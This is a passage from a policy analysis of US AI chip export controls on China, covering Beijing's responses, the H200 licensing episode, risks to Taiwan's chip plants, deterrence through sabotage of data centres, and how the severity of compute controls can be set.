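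On 1 December the commerce ministry again complained about the chip rule, along with investment limits, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and more than twenty measures by the US telecoms regulator. As of 2 December it had still not announced a countermeasure tied to the rule.

### Severity, leverage and what Beijing could lose

The quality of China's leverage explains how hard it retaliated better than the severity of the US controls does. China answered the October 2022 rule with only a complaint, but it answered the affiliates rule, which restricted AI less, with the widest rare earth controls it had ever written. The affiliates rule affected many industries, so it may have looked more severe in Beijing than its effect on AI suggests. But by September 2025 Beijing had also seen a magnet shortage stop American production lines within weeks, which it had not seen in 2022.

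Leverage also explains which exports China chose to restrict. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 per cent of its antimony, according to US government estimates, so American buyers can look for antimony elsewhere. Few manufacturers had an alternative source of heavy rare earth magnets.

But leverage can't explain why Beijing did less in November 2026 than it had in 2025, since the new rule was severe and China was still the dominant supplier of magnets. By then China had more to lose. The truce gave it lower tariffs and kept the affiliates rule suspended, and open retaliation would have put both at risk. In Powell's model, a declining state is less likely to fight if its rival keeps giving it something of value. Washington did not offer the truce in exchange for China accepting chip controls, but the truce may have made China a little more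 willing to accept them.

Chinese leaders may also have minded this control less than its severity suggests. They were already limiting imports of Nvidia's chips to protect domestic producers, so a rule that stopped Chinese companies from renting them abroad partly served the same goal.

China may react more strongly to the April 2026 bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, expects its provisions to be "a pretty big red line" for China. That would make sense because China wants its own chip industry, and a ban on tools, unlike a ban on finished chips, limits Huawei's output. Two controls that cut China's compute by the same amount could therefore provoke very different responses.

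The record may understate how strongly China would react to severe controls, because the threat of retaliation affects which controls Washington is willing to impose. CNA cites American media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, and he told reporters that one wouldn't want to insult China just before arriving. If Washington holds back the most provocative controls, the ones it does impose will make controls in general look safer than they are.

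### The H200 offer

Washington has also loosened its controls, which tests whether milder controls keep China dependent on American chips. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

BIS formally changed its policy in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

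The same week, Chinese customs authorities told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Beijing had blocked the H20 in much the same way from about August 2025.

Beijing appeared to relent later in January, when it approved H200 purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (LexisNexis, *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*). But an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In mid-May, none of the roughly ten companies with American approval had received any (Daily Sabah, *US reportedly clears sales of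 Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*). In July, another official told Congress that "very few" had shipped, the first deliveries since Trump's decision (South China Morning Post, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*).

Sales then picked up briefly. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and said in November that it had stopped. According to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, Nvidia's interim chief executive told CNBC that the company no longer shipped the H200 to anyone. The halt may therefore have had more to do with the chip's age than with China.

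The reported numbers give a rough idea of which government's limit mattered more:

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies by December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Ceiling under US licences (about ten buyers, 75,000 each) | About 750,000 |
| First batch that Beijing approved in January 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
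| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October, if all were H200s at $27,000 each | About 89,000 |

On these figures, Nvidia delivered roughly an eighth of what Washington's licences allowed, and by July Beijing's limit was much lower than Washington's. Prices inside China support this. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes a server with eight H200s on offer for about $900,000, three times its price a year earlier. Buyers would have had little reason to pay that much if they could have freely bought the chips that the American licences allowed.

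CNA also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. At $27,000 each, that many chips would be worth about $16 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia may not have counted them as sales yet, or they may have arrived by other routes. The claim also deserves some caution because it comes from two anonymous people.

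Washington caused part of the delay. It required the chips to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that it could collect its quarter of the revenue, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that an unspecified change on the American side had helped turn Beijing against the purchases. Still, Chinese officials gave the orders to customs officers and companies, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment in its own industry. Lutnick had an interest in blaming China for the failure of his government's policy, but the reports from inside China support his account.

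### Companies wanted the chips, but the government did not

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese rivals from trying so hard to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

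Chinese companies behaved much as Sacks expected. They ordered far more H200s than Nvidia had in stock. By October 2026 three of them had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for another 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia, which Beijing's import limits would not cover, but that BIS returned the applications without a decision.

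The Chinese government behaved as Pottinger would have predicted. It let in some Nvidia H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to run finished models on domestic chips, which reserved a large market for Huawei. For the United States, this is worse than the dependence Sacks had hoped for, because China gains compute while its chipmakers keep their customers.

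Selling chips freely might once have kept China dependent. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Beijing had not stopped companies from buying them. But the H200 offer came after Washington had shown repeatedly over three years that it could cut China off. In 2025 it banned the H20 and allowed it again within a few months. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on the H200 had good reason to expect another reversal, which is a commercial example of Pauly's assurance dilemma.

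BIS can withdraw a harsh control in a day, but it can't restore China's earlier willingness to depend on the United States. Starting with severe controls and relaxing them if China reacts badly would therefore be risky, because China might keep the defences it built in response.

The H200 is a single case with unusual terms, and Beijing may have been holding out for a better offer. When Beijing first blocked the chips, The Standard's sources could not tell whether it wanted to protect its industry or gain leverage in negotiations. A cleaner test would be to offer chips without taking a share of the revenue or routing them through the United States, under a licence that a president could not easily revoke.

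### Whether the controls made China race

China wanted its own AI and chip industries well before October 2022. Deng Xiaoping watched the United States tighten its technology controls on the Soviet Union in the 1980s and concluded that China had to develop its own technology, according to a BBC report retold by HotNews.ro. In 2015, the government's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic production, including semiconductors. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre for AI by 2030.

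State funding grew over the same period. China's main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (up 47 per cent) and 344 billion in 2024 (up 69 per cent). The faster growth fits the view that the controls pushed China to spend more, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. The 2019 round is also an imperfect baseline, because Washington had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei by then.

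Government instructions to buy Chinese chips are more direct evidence of a drive for self-reliance. Beijing has discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they can import foreign ones, and in 2026 China's cabinet issued two regulations on supply-chain security that prompted a search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. Both steps followed years of American controls, but they also coincided with the H200 offer, when Washington was loosening its chip controls. Beijing was therefore not simply adjusting its effort to the severity of the latest rule.

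Companies' behaviour is just as hard to attribute to export controls. Alibaba's capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, mostly because of AI infrastructure. But its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose by 53 per cent in the same quarter, so it had good reason to build data centres with or without export controls. DeepSeek's work on training its next model with Huawei chips is more clearly a reaction to the shortage of Nvidia hardware. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are also looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

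These are all efforts to secure chips. The official statements and spending figures do not show whether Chinese laboratories have also been racing by cutting back on safety tests to get ahead. If Lau is right about Tencent's next models, the November rule's immediate effect is to slow Chinese developers, although a delayed laboratory might then cut its testing to recover lost time. Records of pre-release testing times at Chinese laboratories before and after each new control would be much better evidence of racing than the size of a chip fund.

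## Whether chip controls make an attack on Taiwan or on data centres more likely

The claim that chip controls could lead to an attack is an argument about what leaders in Beijing and Washington would have reason to do. Readers can check its reasoning but cannot yet test its conclusion against events.

The most discussed targets are Taiwan and AI data centres.

### The silicon shield

Taiwan produces about 60 per cent of the world's semiconductors and over 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023). Many people in Taiwan believe this protects the island, because a war would stop the plants and hurt China's economy as much as anyone else's. This supposed protection is known as the *silicon shield*.

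Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that chip controls could turn the shield into a reason to attack. Their argument has four steps:

1. China needs Taiwanese chips, so it has a reason to avoid a war that would stop production.
2. American controls cut China off from the best of these chips, so it has less to lose if production stops.
3. The American lead in AI depends on the same plants, so stopping them would slow the United States much more than China.
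4. The controls therefore give Beijing an extra reason to attack, especially if its leaders think they are about to fall behind for good.

This incentive lasts only while American AI depends on Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in early 2025, but the chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it did, an attack would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such damage would have a reason to act sooner.

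### What China still has to lose

Taiwan's "silicon shield" may never have restrained Beijing. Pottinger judged in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) that Beijing did not yet fear it. Some nationalist commentators in China saw Taiwan's chip plants as a reason to invade. If he is right, the controls can't have removed a restraint on Beijing, because none existed.

If dependence restrains China, the controls have removed only part of that restraint. They target advanced chips, but cars, phones and most other electronics use older ones. A war would also interrupt China's imports of many other Western goods and services. If China's government was unwilling to risk this trade in 2021, it has nearly as much reason to avoid that risk now.

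China also still relies on Taiwan for AI chips. TSMC makes most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent abroad or buy under licence. The stricter the controls, the more they weaken China's stake in the plants' survival. Chinese companies can still hope to get next year's chips from Taiwan under mild controls, but not under controls that close every loophole.

### What stopping the plants would achieve

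Stopping Taiwan's chip plants would not put China ahead soon, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the United States about seven times as many. If Taiwan supplied no more chips to either side and Huawei made the equivalent of a million H100s a year, China would need about twelve years to close the gap.

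This calculation is rough, because old chips fail, Huawei may expand faster, and plants outside Taiwan would still supply the United States with some chips. But it suggests that an attack would mostly keep the American lead at about its current size. That could be valuable to a government that expects the next few years of growth to give its rival a decisive advantage, but much less useful to one that simply wants to overtake the United States.

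Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried, arguing that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI far more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. Their reason is that China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States allotted in total under the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law subsidising domestic chip plants.

China might instead want to capture the plants and run them. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains why this would probably fail. TSMC depends on American software, Japanese chemicals and machines from the Dutch company ASML, which itself depends on German lasers and optics. If any of these suppliers withdrew, production would stop. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly prepared a way to disable the machines remotely.

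Pottinger likewise expects that the plants would struggle to produce much even after a quick Chinese victory, partly because they would need Taiwanese workers to cooperate.

The plants' dependence on foreign suppliers is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to seize them, as Japan seized oilfields in 1941 and 1942. But China might still attack to keep chips from the United States. It wouldn't need the plants to work for that, and the same dependence makes them easier to shut down.

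Chip factories in the United States would reduce that motive, because once the country could make enough advanced chips at home, stopping TSMC's plants in Taiwan would no longer cripple American AI. But Pham and Scholten warn that Washington would then have less reason to defend Taiwan. That could make an attack less risky for Beijing.

### Politics and blockade

Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political considerations to matter most in any decision to attack, and Pottinger thinks semiconductors are unlikely to be a primary factor for or against attacking. Xi Jinping has ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but a weak economy and corruption scandals in the army give him reasons to wait.

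Chip controls therefore have a limited effect on the likelihood of war, but they could still tip the decision if the political arguments for and against it were nearly balanced. The timing is also unfortunate, because China has a party congress in 2027, and Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028, all before the United States is likely to be independent of Taiwan's chip plants.

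Beijing could also pressure Taiwan without invading. Collins and Erickson imagine a crisis in 2027 in which Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around the island for three months. Ships must stop for inspection in or near Chinese ports before sailing to Taiwan, and most commercial traffic stays away. Xi personally promises that the chip plants will keep getting fuel and materials. As food runs low in Taiwan, China offers to protect the island's traffic in exchange for being allowed to buy 51 per cent of TSMC.

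Such a plan would avoid several problems of an invasion. The plants would stay intact, and Washington would have to decide whether to fire first. Foreign suppliers might also keep serving a Chinese-owned TSMC because their own economies would need its chips, in which case the testudo would fail without anyone attacking it.

Collins and Erickson consider this scenario unlikely but worth planning for. Taiwanese engineers might refuse to work for Chinese owners or quietly sabotage the equipment. Taiwan's government could also give itself a veto over any sale of the company.

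Harsher chip controls would make gaining control of TSMC more attractive to China, since it would then have the chips that Washington was withholding. A blockade could also serve as a bargaining tool. Beijing could stop chip shipments to the United States and, as long as it had not bombed the plants, offer to resume them if Washington lifted its controls.

### Using controls to keep China dependent

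Pottinger thinks war would be less likely if the United States and its allies restricted the tools and components China needs to make chips but kept selling it most finished chips. He calls this proposal a "jet-engine strategy" because it targets the difficult parts of a product instead of the product itself. China would continue to rely on imported chips, so Xi would have to expect a severe shortage if he attacked Taiwan.

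Such a policy is possible because Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign suppliers. Naura, the largest, buys components from American, Japanese and European companies. Pottinger would extend the limits to equipment for making the older chips used in vehicles and weapons. A shortage of these older chips would hurt far more of China's economy than a shortage of AI chips.

Pham and Scholten also want China to stay dependent, but they expect broad controls to speed up its drive for self-reliance. They would rather restrict only technology with direct military uses.

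This disagreement is largely about timing. Tool controls make Chinese chips scarcer at first, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The controls could therefore keep China dependent for the rest of this decade before making it more independent in the next. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their case assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over time. Someone who expected the greatest danger in the next few years could reasonably choose Pottinger's policy.

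But American policy differs from what Pottinger proposed. Washington restricts the best AI chips as well as the tools to make them, so China has fewer imports left to lose. Beijing has also refused some of the AI chips it was offered, so Washington can't create dependence just by offering to sell them. Pottinger's strategy is more convincing for older chips, which Chinese factories need in huge numbers.

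### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the Taiwan argument, AI is one of several reasons for a war that might happen anyway, but it would be the main reason for an attack on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of such attacks could keep the peace, and they call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

MAIM is named after *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Rivals might also disable it for fear that the state will lose control of its AI, so good intentions would not protect the state.

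Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They might then get an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the system so that the finished model performs badly. If hidden sabotage failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances, rivals might attack or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

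The developer could not easily protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff will stay safe only if each side knows which projects the other would consider intolerable and how it would respond. They recommend inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run everyday services, and they want large facilities built far from cities in case of an attack.

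### Do chip controls fit with MAIM?

Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrence with chip controls, which they justify mainly as a way to keep AI from terrorists and small rogue states. They hope China would guard its own chips for the same reason, just as Russia accepted American help to secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. Such controls fit well with MAIM, because deterrence works only if the actors with large stocks of chips respond to threats.

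The same plan also covers controls against China. One of its examples of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that illegally sends its chips to China, and it rejects selling AI chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries.

This is harder to reconcile with their own theory, which holds that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". American officials have said that they want the largest possible lead. If the theory is right and controls give the United States that lead, we should expect China to eventually sabotage American AI.

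A defender of the plan could reply that controls don't weaken MAIM. China doesn't need a large share of the world's AI chips to launch cyberattacks or missiles, so it could still stop an American bid for dominance. The controls would only slow China's own AI projects.

But this requires both governments to agree on when a lead becomes a bid for dominance, and a lead that grows a little every quarter has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. Chip controls also give Beijing no information about what American laboratories are building, so without inspections it would have to rely on spies.

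Severe controls could also make the deterrence less mutual, because a China with few large data centres would lose little if the two countries began sabotaging each other's. Washington could threaten Chinese ports or power stations instead, but that would bring both countries closer to a general war.

Chip controls are therefore compatible with MAIM if they keep chips away from terrorists or leave China moderately behind, but not if the aim is a lead that China would consider intolerable.

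### Why a race might lead to a strike

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a US race to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, would be extremely dangerous if the usual assumptions behind it are true. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper does not defend these assumptions.

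A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China would see an American project to gain one as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip plants before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

They think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race with China to win. The second is that the United States hides its progress, but a project of that size would probably show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The third is that China thinks its own chance of winning is good enough to leave the American project alone.

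Chip controls undermine the last of these conditions. They are meant to leave China behind, so if they work, its leaders will have less hope of winning.

The controls also make espionage a less useful alternative to an attack. A state that can steal its rival's model might not need to bomb the data centre where it was trained, but it still needs chips to run the model. Although running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, running millions of copies for research or military work could take an enormous number.

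Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an attempt to keep a general technological lead, so their argument isn't an objection to every chip control. They expect that if AI improved gradually, China could keep rough military parity and neither country would have such a strong reason to attack.

### Why a strike may be unlikely

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races might be beaten, start a war or lose control of its own AI. But they see good reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI.

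Politicians may not believe in superintelligence enough to fight over it. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND, and a post by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney arguing that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work.

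Rendall and colleagues do not consider these reasons conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

**Nuclear weapons.** Suppose that Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and thinks this would be as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that a limited strike would halve that chance if it did not escalate. If the strike had no other drawbacks, it would make sense as long as the risk of it leading to nuclear war was below about 18 per cent. If Beijing saw only a 2 per cent chance of a decisive American advantage, the strike would make sense only if that risk was below about 1 per cent.

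If harsher controls increased China's estimate from 30 to 50 per cent, the acceptable risk would rise to about a third. These invented numbers illustrate how controls could make a strike seem reasonable to leaders who already believed AI would be decisive. The controls would make almost no difference to leaders who did not believe this.

Nuclear deterrence also affects the choice of target. American data centres are mostly on American soil, while TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and no guarantee that the United States would defend it. A government that wanted to slow American AI might consider Taiwan the less dangerous target, though it could be wrong.

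Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how seriously it takes superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may regard talk of superintelligence as hype, and note that it seems to be focusing on practical uses of AI such as robotics.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list the controls, along with American progress and rhetoric, among the things that might cause Chinese leaders to reconsider. When a rival gives up billions of dollars in sales to withhold a technology, they could naturally conclude that the technology is extremely important. A harsh control could therefore strengthen that belief, and make an attack more likely, even before the control has reduced China's compute.

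A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not how capable its models are. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. A preventive strike has to come before the rival finishes developing its AI, but the attacker may not know how close the rival is. Some leaders would wait for better evidence and others would strike too early. In a crisis, even an unjustified fear that AI had made a first strike possible could push leaders towards a preemptive attack.

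Destroying data centres would often only delay a rival's AI development. If the United States were doubling its compute every year, losing half of it would set the country back by about a year, as long as it could buy replacements. To cause a lasting setback, the attacker would also have to cut off the supply of new chips. A strike on data centres would therefore be more useful if combined with an attack on Taiwan, but the combination would also be much more likely to start a major war.

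If the strike in the nuclear example reduced the chance of a decisive American advantage only from 30 to 27 per cent, Beijing should not accept more than about a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war. The sceptics' argument therefore applies more strongly to missile strikes than to covert sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. A government might try sabotage even if it expected to gain only a few months.

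### When controls would add to the danger

Chip controls would be most dangerous if they left China with no realistic way to keep up while its leaders believed that AI was about to decide the balance of power. The danger would grow if China had already lost access to Taiwanese chips and the United States still depended on them. An attack on Taiwan's chip plants would then reduce China's own computing power only slightly and could slow American AI for years. Intelligence Rising produced attacks of this general kind, although its players had little to lose.

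That situation could arise before 2030 if Washington closed the remaining loopholes faster than TSMC and other companies built plants outside Taiwan. The same restrictions would be less dangerous later, when stopping Taiwan's plants would do less damage to the United States.

Controls could reduce the danger if, without them, China would come so close to a decisive advantage that the United States might attack first. They could also give Washington a reason to slow down. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States builds a superintelligence despite seeing a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers that just as bad as losing control.

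If a chip control reduced China's chance of winning the race to 5 per cent, the United States would be safer not building superintelligence. If it stopped, and China could verify this, China would also have less reason to sabotage or attack American data centres. But if the United States used the extra time to extend its lead, China would still fear losing, with little hope of catching up.

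## Ways to set the severity of a compute control

A government can make a chip control harsher or milder by changing which chips it covers, how many it lets through, who may use them and how long the restriction lasts. Two controls that eventually deprive China of the same amount of compute can therefore carry different risks, because one may act faster or be harder to undo.

### Performance thresholds

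The simplest setting is a performance limit. Since January 2026, a chip bound for China has qualified for case-by-case license review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, but its newer Blackwell chips do not.

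A performance threshold limits the quality of the chips a target can buy, but not the number. If the banned chip is twice as fast as the best permitted one, a buyer can use two slower chips instead and pay more for electricity, space and networking. The target's loss grows slowly, and the sender can reverse it by raising the threshold, so Beijing has little reason to treat a high threshold as an emergency.

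However, a fixed threshold becomes harsher every year. Suppose the limit starts at half the TPP of the best American chip, and the best chip doubles in speed every two years. After four years, China can buy chips only an eighth as fast as the best one.

Companies also design chips to fit the limit. After Nvidia slowed the links between its chips in 2022, BIS replaced its link-speed test with one for performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay within the new limit but defeat its purpose. Sellers may have to notify BIS about these chips, and BIS may restrict them later. The gray zone makes the rule harder to evade, but it also means that Beijing can't count on chips within the published limit staying unrestricted.

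### Caps on volume

A cap limits how much compute a country can buy in total. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied one to dozens of countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls it a "global rationing system". Close American allies would have been able to buy almost freely, companies in countries such as India and Poland would have raced each other for a share of a national quota, and China would have been barred from buying.

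The January 2026 policy on H200s caps Chinese purchases at half the American volume. Sellers must also certify that these exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

A cap tied to American purchases rises with them, so it doesn't tighten by itself. Its effect depends heavily on the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and the United States had about 14 million. If China could buy half as much new compute of every kind as the United States, it would have 9 million by the time the United States had 28 million, and the American advantage would shrink from sevenfold to about threefold. A cap of one seventh would keep the advantage at sevenfold.

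Washington could raise or lower such a cap quickly, though it could not recover chips it had already let through. If it published the ratio, Chinese leaders would also know how far behind Washington meant to keep them. They might resent that, but they could plan for it. The cap would work only if officials could count chips accurately, including smuggled and rented ones.

### Chips or chipmaking tools

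A ban on finished chips starts to slow the growth of a target's compute within months, and the sender can resume sales almost as fast. Controls on chipmaking tools act over years by limiting what new factories can produce. Lifting them also has little effect for years, because factories have to install the machines and learn to use them well.

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Beijing can interpret a chip ban as an attempt to stay ahead for now, but it is more likely to see a tool ban as an attempt to stop China from ever catching up.

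### Users and uses

A sender can also restrict only particular buyers or purposes. It might sell chips to hospitals but not to companies that supply the army, which would harm the target less than a full ban and look less like an attack on its whole economy.

It is difficult to find out who the buyer is. Vedomosti's *Трамп* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation that found Nvidia was selling its most advanced chips to at least two US-based companies under Chinese control. One had changed its name after its parent company was blacklisted. BIS therefore looks at where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This is easier to check than how the buyer uses the chips, but it places much the same restrictions on a Chinese shopping site as on a weapons laboratory.

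### The rule of 16 November 2026

The November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP*, which is the total TPP of all the chips involved. The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

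Each H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The rule counts only the compute that restricted companies can use, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this provision if it rents only 700 of them to those companies.

That is a sharp change from the usual test, which was whether Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told operators earlier in November to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. Under that instruction, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies.

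One way to judge the number is to ask how long it would take to train a large model without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. This table assumes that H100s run at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed:

| Threshold in aggregate TPP | H100s | Time needed for 10²⁶ operations |
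|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 76 | About 105 years |
| 12 million (the actual rule) | 758 | About 10.6 years |
| 120 million | 7,576 | About 13 months |
| 460 million | 29,000 | About 100 days |

Training with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, but 758 chips would still be far too few for a model of this size. They are enough for experiments, smaller models or a modest service. If Washington only wanted to stop large training runs, it could triple or quadruple the threshold with little loss to that aim. Cutting the threshold to 1.2 million would mostly affect start-ups and researchers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the actual threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a licence.

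The severity of a compute threshold depends as much on how BIS counts access as on the number it sets. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether operators must add together the access they give to separate restricted customers. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies needs a licence if the rentals are counted together, but may not need one if they are counted separately.

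The rule combines "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of 40 unconnected sites, or 28,000 in total. It could use them to serve users but not to train one large model, because training would require the chips to exchange data constantly, which would make the sites linked.

The rule also covers middlemen, so a data centre may need a licence if its customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

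BIS will review licence applications case by case. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting them, but BIS has not said what it will consider. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also stresses that the rule is not a ban. If all of China's rented compute needed licences, on ChinaTalk's figures refusing every application would cut China's compute for advanced training by a third, refusing half would cut it by a sixth, and approving nearly all would have little effect beyond the paperwork. Officials can therefore change the rule's severity without changing its text, and Beijing can only infer how strict the rule is from their decisions.

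The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

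American companies are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the buyers, products and quantities. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company qualifies if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary headquartered in California might therefore qualify, although it would still count as Chinese under the worldwide data centre control.

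The data centre control has its own exemption for *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. The exemption allows the control to restrict the development of general AI models while sparing an ordinary business. But the same chips can do both jobs, so someone has to check that an exempt data centre hasn't switched to developing general models.

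### Speed and notice

The November rule took effect quickly, three days after its release. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported four days before the release that the rule was coming. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime. Shipments already on their way got a 30-day grace period, and existing rentals got 90 days.

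Short notice stops a target from stockpiling, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before December 2024. But it gives the target no time to adjust and makes the next restriction harder to predict. Computing time cannot be stored, so a sender can announce a limit on rented compute well in advance without letting the target build a reserve. A developer might still rush to finish a training run before the deadline.

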